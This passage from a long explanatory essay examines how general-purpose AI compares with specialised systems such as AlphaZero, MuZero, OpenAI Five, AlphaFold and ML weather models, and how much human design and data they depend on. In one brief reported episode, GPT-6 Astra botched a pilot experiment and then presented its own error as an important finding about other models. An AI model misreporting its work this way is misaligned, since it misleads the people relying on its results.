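These models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two versions of one model with 14 billion parameters, using only mathematical problems. One version learned to imitate written solutions. The other used reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and earning a reward when the final answer was right. The second version also improved in other fields, while the first often lost some of its general ability.

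A likely reason is that imitation pulls a model towards somebody else's way of writing, while reinforcement learning mostly makes the model's own successful attempts more frequent. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. The experiment is good evidence that practice in one subject can help with others, and that the training method matters as well as the subject. It used one fairly small model, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in leading models.

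*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) tests transfer between two puzzle games. The agent is a language model that writes down the rules it infers and revises them after each game. After training on Minesweeper, it kept improving at Frozen Lake, where the player must cross ice without falling into a hole, even though its parameters were frozen. An agent trained on Frozen Lake also improved at Minesweeper. These results show that a model can learn a new game through its own notes. Determining whether practice at the old game helped would also require knowing how quickly the same model learns without it.

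### Specialists against generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to outperform generalists, because finite resources produce better results when devoted to a few tasks than when spread over many. They doubt that an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as one trained only on proteins. Gato's results at Atari fit this argument. But the argument is about systems with equal resources, and a generalist often has far more. Developers who can spread a model's cost over a hundred uses can afford a much larger model than anyone would build for a single use.

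Specialised chess programs are far stronger than general-purpose models. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose models, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, put o3's strength at about 1,200 Elo points, an ordinary amateur rating. The leading chess programs are more than 2,000 points stronger. By the Elo formula, o3 would score the equivalent of about one win in 100,000 games against them.

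General-purpose models have improved greatly since, but a chess program still has the advantage of checking millions of positions a second. A general-purpose model with access to a computer can run such a program. Whether that counts as the model playing chess depends on whether one is judging the network or the whole system, though the distinction doesn't matter to a user who only wants a good move.

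The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six hard problems, each worth seven points. In 2024, DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof learned much as AlphaZero had, but with steps in a proof instead of moves in a game, and a program called Lean checked each proof. People first had to translate the problems into the formal languages the systems used. Together, the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while students get four and a half hours for three problems.

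A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. Each solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, for a gold-medal score of 35 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main developments of the year.

The comparison is uncontrolled, because the problems were different, AI had advanced in the meantime, and the general-purpose models had also practised mathematics intensively. But it shows that a specialist system's lead can disappear within a year, and that the new models no longer needed people to translate the questions. People still had to mark the answers, because Lean cannot check a proof written in ordinary English.

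By November 2026, AI had moved on from school competitions to famous open problems. An OpenAI system produced a proof for the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind modern particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. The written version is 1,147 pages long.

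A general-purpose model can do research mathematics without specializing in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI also presents it as a leader in web browsing, programming and professional work.

Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that large models are specialised internally. Many use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and different parts of the network handle different inputs. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this design as an admission that specialisation works. It may well explain how one model avoids negative transfer, but it does not make the model narrow, because the parts train together and the user gets one system that covers all the tasks. The reply also weakens the original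 prediction, since no result could count against it if a generalist that loses is evidence for specialisation and one that wins must have specialised internally.

People often use both narrow and general systems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use the language models for different jobs, such as reviewing literature, writing and programming.

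### Level on an index, unequal at work

A general-purpose model can be much better at some tasks than at others, and an overall score does not show where. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical benchmarks alone, but scored 164 on the software engineering benchmarks, behind Fable's 167.

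Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of the study, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

The two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. They warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements first.

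Some of the mistakes were on easier parts of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A person who could solve research-level mathematics would probably have noticed the error. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

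In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

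The 17-point gap shows that models with equal benchmark results can differ greatly in their usefulness to a particular employer. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general, because there were only 11 tasks. A model that scored 100% on two tasks where its rival scored zero, and tied on the rest, would lead by 18 points. The ranking also depends on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, even though Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

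Lists of what these models cannot do go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems struggled to count objects in a picture, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors during long tasks. Performance on long tasks has improved the most clearly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, which would be unlikely if it never recovered from errors.

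Paid work is a harder test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, including architecture, 3D design and video. An AI succeeds on a project only if human judges think its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, but still fell short of the professional standard on more than four in five projects.

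### One general ability or many trained skills?

Some observers describe the leading models as general but uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". Others would call such a model a very large collection of separately trained skills. On that view, it resembles the bundle of narrow programs behind a switch, except that the skills share one network.

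The two views predict different results on tasks that nobody has prepared the model for. If the model has a general ability, it should usually cope with them. If it has only a collection of skills, its performance should drop sharply outside the areas developers trained it in.

The best evidence for general ability comes from unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3, a test from an organisation that Chollet co-founded, puts a system into small games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9%, according to OpenAI. A bundle of programs written for known games could not do this. The test does not fully meet Chollet's requirement that the situation be new to the developers too, because they knew the format and could train models on similar games. Even so, working out the rules and goal of a new game while playing it is far beyond what AlphaZero's chess player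 could do.

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is better evidence that the models' abilities are trained skills. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Clearly defined tasks are also the ones where a program can check the answer and supply a reward for reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from training after the first broad stage, including refinement for specific tasks. AI companies also pay for environments where models can practise. The pattern is not conclusive, however, because clearly defined tasks may be easier for any capable system.

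The results fit a mixture of the two views. The models can do so many tasks without retraining that "narrow" no longer describes them, but how well they do each one still depends heavily on what they were trained on. The controlled experiment with mathematics suggests how both can be true, since training on one subject also improved performance in others, but only with a suitable method. Further experiments of this kind, on larger models and more subjects, would be more informative than another overall ranking.

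### Artificial adaptive intelligence

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes a stage between narrow and general AI, defined by how much people have to adjust a system. Kriuk measures this by the number of hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose instead of the system learning them, such as the step size η in gradient descent or the number of layers in a network. A system has artificial adaptive intelligence to the extent that it needs no such settings from people and still performs competitively on a wide variety of tasks.

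Kriuk distinguishes four stages. In narrow systems, people choose many of the settings, or hyperparameters. In automated systems, another algorithm chooses them, but that algorithm has settings of its own. Adaptive systems have no settings for people to choose, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk accepts that no system without hyperparameters exists yet, and proposes adaptive systems as a direction for research.

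Kriuk argues that making language models larger has not been enough. He grants that they cover a very wide range of tasks, but people still choose the prompts, the step size for fine-tuning and what information a model retrieves, all of which he also counts as hyperparameters. The models also cannot change their own structure, so a transformer stays a transformer even when a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, would suit the problem better.

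The point about structure is weaker for models that can use a computer, which can write a program that builds a decision tree, run it and report the result. The model's network stays the same, but the system has used a different method. Counting prompts as settings also goes too far, because employees need to be told what the job is too, and nobody would call them less adaptable for it.

Kriuk is right that broader systems still need people, and argues that they need more of them. Building and running a leading model in 2026 takes far more people than building a narrow model did in 2016. But total headcount is a poor measure of dependence when one model does thousands of tasks. If a narrow system takes ten people and a general-purpose model takes 5,000, the general-purpose model needs fewer people per task once it replaces more than 500 narrow ones.

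A count of hyperparameters also leaves out some of the most important human decisions. Even if a system chose its own network, step size and training schedule, people might still have picked its data and written its reward function, and a badly chosen reward could do more harm than a badly chosen step size. The count can also fall without the system becoming more independent. If a developer hard-codes a setting, users have one fewer to choose, but the developer has still chosen it.

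## What people design into a system

Hyperparameters are only some of the decisions people make before a system starts to learn. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, trained for 40 days without anyone intervening. Before it started, its developers had settled:

- **the task**: winning at Go on a 19 × 19 board, under one exact set of scoring rules
- **the inputs and actions**: grids showing where the black and white stones are and recently were, and a choice between the 361 points and passing
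- **the architecture**: a convolutional network with 40 blocks of layers
- **the reward**: +1 for a win and −1 for a loss
- **the search procedure**: a Monte Carlo tree search that runs 1,600 simulations before each training move
- **the training settings**: for example, a new version of the network replaces the old one only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games.

An algorithm chose some of the search settings, but people told it what to optimise.

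### Marcus's four variables

The psychologist Gary Marcus compares decisions like these with what an animal is born with. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, a would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights, and experience would do the rest. Marcus doesn't say what the function f is, so the equation predicts nothing by itself. It works as a checklist of places to look for human contributions.

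AlphaGo Zero has entries under all four headings. Its tree search is a built-in algorithm. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the average forecast after that move so far, P is the probability the network gives the move, N is how often the search has tried it, T is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A 15 times and move B once. If A has Q = 0.6 and P = 0.5, its total is 0.725. If B has Q = 0.5 and P = 0.3, its total is 1.1, so the search looks at B next, although A has done better so far. Training improves the network that supplies P and the forecasts, but it never changes the formula.

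Designers also build in convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every point on the board, so a network that learns a pattern in one corner can recognise it in another. A filter that covers a 3 × 3 patch needs nine weights. A layer that connected each of the 361 points to each of 361 outputs separately would need 130,321, and would have to learn the same pattern again in every location.

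The developers also supplied the rules and the board's symmetries. Rotating and reflecting a Go position gives eight equivalent versions, and AlphaGo Zero trained on all of them. Chess doesn't have these symmetries, so DeepMind left them out of AlphaZero. Marcus points out that this choice also required human knowledge.

Marcus argues that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to this structure. He compares it with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, DQN, which had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific inputs beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He suspects that DeepMind tried a system like DQN on Go and never reported the failure, but he offers no evidence.

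DeepMind's own measurements support him better. AlphaGo Zero has an Elo rating of 5,185 with its search and 3,055 when it plays the network's top-ranked move without searching. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The developers also tested the architecture on a fixed set of games. A newer type of convolutional network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

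Marcus was bolder about convolution, writing that he would be "astonished" if a version without it, or something that did similar work, played as well after comparable training. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program that came close to superhuman strength, so very strong play doesn't require convolution. But people designed the transformer too, and the result doesn't show that comparable training would be enough to match the convolutional version.

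### What "without human knowledge" means

DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero very differently. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate, and learning "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules".

The two accounts disagree less about the facts than the title suggests. The same paper lists the knowledge AlphaGo Zero uses: the rules, the scoring method, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries. Marcus mainly objects that the title and abstract would lead a reader to expect a much shorter list. He adds that the developers knew a great deal about Go. One of the 17 authors was Fan Hui, a former European champion, and ten had worked on the original AlphaGo.

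Human examples helped AlphaGo get started, but AlphaGo Zero showed that a superhuman Go program doesn't need human games or human strategy. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but within 24 hours the self-taught program played better. A third program, AlphaGo Master, used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and hand-made Go features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11.

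### Planning without the rules

MuZero, the next program in the series, removed one item on Marcus's list. AlphaZero uses the game's rules in its search to work out the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaces all three uses with a network that learns to predict what matters for planning (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

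The network has three parts:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

**p**ᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns what the program has observed into a list of numbers, s⁰. Given an imagined action aᵏ, g produces the next list, sᵏ, and a predicted reward, rᵏ. Then f gives the move probabilities and a forecast of the result, as AlphaZero's network does. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the following five steps of the real game and with the results of the search. The list sᵏ only has to support good predictions, so it need not look like a chessboard.

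MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of the human testers, after the equivalent of more than ten years of continuous play on each game.

MuZero still needed the real game during training to enforce the rules, supply the result and identify the legal moves in the current position. Schrittwieser and colleagues also drew on their knowledge of the rules of chess when they gave it the last 100 positions, rather than AlphaZero's eight, so that it could predict draws correctly.

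*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) traces how each program in the series removed a limitation of the one before. Some human contributions disappeared along the way, but others lasted throughout:

| Supplied by people | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games to learn from | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-made strategic features | Yes | No | No | No |
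| Rules for use inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encoding of positions and moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network design and tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for winning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Marcus predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. He was half right, because MuZero needed less knowledge than AlphaZero but had more machinery than DQN, including a tree search. He also wrote that tree search was of little value in Atari games. Extra search during play did help much less in Atari than in Go, but search during training made a large difference in Ms. Pac-Man, the only Atari game where the team tested this.

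### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that building in knowledge is usually a mistake even when it works. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from the history of AI:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems.
2. This helps in the short term.
3. Progress then levels off, partly because the added knowledge makes the system too complicated to benefit from more computing power.
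4. Computing power keeps getting cheaper.
5. So general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, win in the end.

His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. In speech recognition, statistical methods in the 1970s beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

AlphaZero's results in Go fit the argument. It was not given the board's symmetries, yet it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It played 21 million training games to its opponent's 4.9 million, and the extra practice may have made up for the missing knowledge. Rotations and reflections can turn one position into at most eight. If the cost of computing halves every two years, it falls by the same factor of eight in six years.

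The design of the outputs also mattered little. Silver and colleagues had encoded chess moves in a way that reflects how the pieces move. When they tried a plain list of all possible moves instead, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

Sutton wants people to build in "meta-methods" that can discover things, rather than the discoveries themselves. He doesn't claim that systems can do without human design, and his argument doesn't show that they can. He regards tree search as a meta-method, while Marcus considers it a prime example of built-in structure, so AlphaZero, which uses tree search, counts as a success for both of them.

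Marcus and Sutton disagree about more specific structure. Marcus proposed ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, places and causes. Sutton lists space, objects and symmetries among the things people should stop building in. But he accepts that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are assumptions about space. The historical record supports his argument against building in detailed expert knowledge more than his argument against building in broad assumptions like these.

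The argument also works best where more computing power produces more experience. A Go program can use extra computing power to play another million games against itself, but a hospital can't use it to get data on more patients. When data is limited or the budget is fixed, knowledge that helps only in the short term may still be worth having.

### OpenAI Five: turning a video game into a task

Go has simple rules and a natural reward. A game like Dota 2 takes much more design work. Two teams of five players try to destroy a building in the other team's base, and each player controls a character called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, much of the map is hidden, and the rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built a system that beat the world champions.

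The team first simplified the task by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 (Chollet counts 16) of the game's 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units at once.

People see Dota 2 on a screen, but OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step, such as the position and health of every visible unit. Drawing the screen in every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. The numbers included nearly everything a human player could find out, though a person has to click around the map to see it all. The system acted on every fourth frame, which gave it an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds, close to a person's. At each step it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

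Five copies of one network, each with about 159 million parameters, controlled the five heroes. The network was mostly an LSTM, a design that carries a memory from one step to the next. It learned by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones so that it would still be able to beat earlier strategies.

Hand-written rules decided which items each hero bought and in what order, which abilities it improved, which items it kept ready for use, and how the team's courier delivered purchases. During training, the developers varied the purchases at random, drawing on records of what people buy. These records were the only data from human games that they used. A separate program chose the heroes before each match. It looked up the network's predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams and assumed that the opponents would choose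 well.

Berner and colleagues believe the system would have become stronger if the network had made more of these decisions itself, but handing over a decision was risky. When the network first controlled "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero, it used the action worse than the script had, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games full of bad buybacks. The team had to introduce the action in a small share of games and raise the share gradually.

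### Writing the reward

A reward only for winning would arrive after about 20,000 steps, with little indication of which ones had mattered. The team therefore added rewards for events that good players consider useful. They wrote the list once, at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only small changes. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
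|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |

A kill brings gold and experience, which have rewards of their own, so the team subtracted 0.6 for each kill to avoid rewarding the same event too much.

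The team then subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's, because whatever helps one side hurts the other. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect more rewards near the end, so the team also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the time in minutes. At 30 minutes, the reward for a unit of gold was 22% of its original value.

The last adjustment, called team spirit, determined how far the heroes shared their rewards:

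rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0, that hero keeps all 10. With τ = 0.3, it gets 7.6 and the others get 0.6 each, and with τ = 1 everyone gets 2. A low τ makes it easier for each hero to learn which of its own actions worked. The developers raised τ during training because winning depends on the whole team.

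Extra rewards can change which strategy scores highest, and so what a system learns to do. At the start of a game, gaining 833 units of gold earned a hero as much reward as winning. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives each situation s a value Φ(s) and, in the simplest version, adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the game moves from s to s′. Over a whole game, the intermediate values cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If all finished games have the same Φ, this total is the same for every strategy, so the extra rewards don't change which strategy is best.

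OpenAI's rewards resembled this technique but lacked its guarantee. For example, a hero kept its reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing the gold, so the amounts didn't cancel. The lack of a guarantee seems to have mattered a little. A team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues think training didn't find this improvement because it hardly affected the reward.

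### Ten months of surgery

The team kept changing the network, its inputs and its available actions, while Dota 2's publisher kept updating the game. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been too expensive, so the team used a method it called "surgery" to alter the network while preserving its skill.

In the simplest cases, the new network had to behave exactly like the old one at first. Suppose part of a network computes 2x₁, and the developers want to add another input, x₂. They change the calculation to 2x₁ + 0·x₂. The output stays the same, and training can then change the zero to a more useful value. The team performed more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months, including one that doubled the network's memory.

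OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 teams. Its win rate was 99.4%, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.

Afterwards, the team trained a new network from scratch with the final design. This run, called Rerun, took two months and about a fifth of the original run's computing power, and its network won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The surgeries had saved time but left the original network weaker than a fresh one. The ten months had mainly produced the design, which Rerun could not have started without.

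### Essential or merely convenient?

The best way to find out whether a human contribution was essential is to remove it and train again. Berner and colleagues did this for several parts of OpenAI Five:

- With a reward only for winning and losing, the network learned far more slowly, but it still became good enough to beat a hand-written program consistently.
- The team had assigned heroes to particular areas of the map and penalised them for leaving. Removing this rule made little difference.
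- Training with 80 heroes instead of 17 was only about 20% slower.

All three aids seem helpful but not essential, though the experiments covered only early training on a much smaller scale than the full project. Nobody showed that a network could reach champion level with a reward only for winning. Each experiment also removed just one aid, so a network might still learn nothing if all three were removed.

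Developers sometimes helped a system without planning to, which made the help hard to notice. An item called Divine Rapier falls to the ground when its owner dies, and the enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five got access to it late in training and had no trouble. In Rerun, the item was available from the start, and the network's skill began to fall once it used the item. When the team repeated the experiment with the item banned, skill kept improving. The order in which the developers happened to add features seems to have served as a curriculum.

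Every system here needed people to choose a measure of success, a way to receive information and act, a learning procedure, and a game to practise in. MuZero could use a different search and OpenAI Five a different reward, but neither could have started without one. Records of human games, Go strategy, symmetries and game rules for planning were useful but turned out not to be necessary for the levels these programs reached.

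### Has the design effort fallen?

The amount of human design work needed for a new task has fallen enormously. In 2018, Marcus complained that AlphaZero relied entirely on programmers to supply the rules and representations of each game. OpenAI Five took ten months of design work for a single game. GPT-6 Astra can now work out the rules and goals of the small games in ARC-AGI-3 for itself, and general-purpose models play Slay the Spire well without anyone designing a player for it.

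The two results aren't directly comparable, because beating Slay the Spire at its basic difficulty is much easier than beating the Dota 2 champions. Neither shows that a general-purpose model is superhuman at a game in the strict sense.

People still add structure when they want the best result on a particular task, but they can now add some of it through written instructions. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, uses instructions to make an existing model act as a panel of doctors. Writing them took knowledge of how doctors reason, just as designing OpenAI's reward took knowledge of Dota 2, but nobody had to design or train a new network. Most of the design effort now goes into the general-purpose model, which is shared across thousands of tasks.

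## The data and practice environments that people supply

Even a well-designed network can do nothing useful until it has learned from experience. It can learn from records of human or natural activity, such as internet text or weather measurements, or from examples that people have labelled, such as the graded photographs used to train the retinopathy detector. It can also practise in a simulator, such as a program that enforces the rules of Go. Each source depends on human work, though people may have done that work long before anyone thought of training an AI system.

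### Fifty years of protein structures

AlphaFold 2 learned from records of protein structures that biologists had been collecting for almost half a century. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The most common way to determine the shape is X-ray crystallography. A laboratory makes a pure sample of the protein, crystallizes it, fires X-rays at the crystals and uses the scattered rays to work out where the atoms are. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that determining a single structure takes months to years.

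The results go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive. Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* that it opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 250,000. About 60,000 structural biologists have contributed, according to *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*.

Depositing a structure in the Protein Data Bank was voluntary at first. Scientists who worried about losing valuable data petitioned to make deposit a condition of publication (Berman and Burley, 2025, *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*). An international committee published guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually adopted the rule. Curators check each new entry's chemistry, compare its sequence with other databases and standardise the names of its atoms. Since 2008, crystallographers have also had to submit their X-ray measurements,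 so the archive can test a proposed structure against the evidence for it. In 2023 this processing cost the American branch of the archive about $420 per structure, less than 1% of the cost of determining even an easy one.

Berman and Burley estimate that redoing the laboratory work behind the 214,070 structures held in the Protein Data Bank in 2023 would cost about $21 billion. This assumes an average of $100,000 per structure, as RCSB PDB's *Impact* states. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives $70,000 for high-throughput laboratories, which would bring the total to about $15 billion. AlphaFold trained only on structures released by 30 April 2018, so a 2017 estimate of $12 billion is the closest to the cost of its examples. Training the first network on them took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

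DeepMind couldn't avoid this dependence by letting a network practise, as AlphaZero had, because nobody had a program that could distinguish good guesses from bad ones with little computation. Simulating a protein's physics takes too much computing power even for medium-sized proteins, and accurate physical models are hard to produce.

### What related sequences add

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratories had determined the structure of only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins by 2021. Protein sequences are far more plentiful than known structures because reading DNA is much cheaper than determining a structure. Sequences also contain indirect evidence about a protein's shape.

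Suppose two amino acids are far apart on a protein's chain but touch when it folds, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel each other, and the protein may stop working unless a second mutation makes the other one positive. Related proteins in different species will therefore tend to have opposite charges at these two positions. Imagine 100 such proteins, with each position positive in half of them and negative in the other half. If the positions varied independently, about 50 proteins would have opposite charges there. If 95 do, the two positions are probably in contact.

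AlphaFold receives a protein's amino acid sequence, aligned with the sequences of related proteins, and sometimes the known structures of a few similar proteins. Its developers didn't specify which statistic it should calculate from the aligned sequences. During training, they hid some of the amino acids and had the network predict them, much as a language model learns to fill in missing words. At the same time, they trained it to predict the positions of the atoms, using structures from the PDB as the correct answers.

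AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 sequences related to a protein, while having more than 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues therefore assembled their own collection of 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families, partly from catalogues of genes found in soil and seawater. When they removed it and repeated their predictions for the proteins in a blind contest, average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Removing a similar public collection instead lowered it by 0.7 points, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. Each collection could largely replace the other, but for some proteins AlphaFold needed at least one of them.

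### A reconstruction of past weather

Most weather forecasting networks learn from records that are partly the output of a physics program. Weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere at scattered places and times, but a network like FourCastNet needs a complete map at regular intervals. ERA5, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, provides one for every hour, with points about 31 kilometres apart. It now goes back to January 1940 (Hersbach, 2023, *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*).

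To fill the gaps, the Centre combines the measurements with a short forecast from its physical model. For a single temperature, the best estimate x minimises

J(x) = (x − f)² / σ_f² + (x − y)² / σ_y²

where f is the forecast, y is the measurement, and σ_f and σ_y are the typical sizes of their errors. If the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 2°C and a thermometer reads 13°C with a typical error of 1°C, the best estimate is 12.4°C. It is closer to the thermometer because the thermometer is more reliable. The real calculation adjusts the whole atmosphere at the start of a 12-hour period, runs the physical model forward and compares the result with every measurement at the time someone took it.

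*The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) counts 94.6 billion measurements of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2019. The daily number rose from about 750,000 to 24 million over that period, mostly because of new satellites. The team also had to correct for faulty instruments, including an old satellite sensor with leaking pressure cells.

In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 39 years of ERA5 weather data. The network takes two maps of the world's weather, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then uses its prediction as a new input and repeats the process to produce a ten-day forecast. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. The team left rainfall out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall data have known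 biases. Lam and colleagues write that such networks depend "critically" on data prepared with physical models and shouldn't be seen as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

That was true in 2022, but dependence on physical models has since weakened. *HealDA* (2026) describes a network that does one of the physical model's jobs, turning raw measurements into a global map, although it learned to do this from ERA5. GraphDOP, another system from the European Centre, trains only on measurements, according to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026). In May 2026, *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, reported that systems working directly from measurements were still significantly behind operational forecasts. By September, the model in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which takes in and predicts raw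 measurements, had set new records.

The physical model may therefore be like the human games in AlphaGo's training, which helped at first but weren't essential. A network would still need measurements from satellites and weather stations, both to learn from and to start a forecast from the current weather.

### Fifty thousand people labelling photographs

Most labelling needs paid workers, but people sometimes supply labels for free, as when they mark an email as spam without meaning to train anything. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, point out that this works well for spam because users have a reason to label it correctly and do so consistently.

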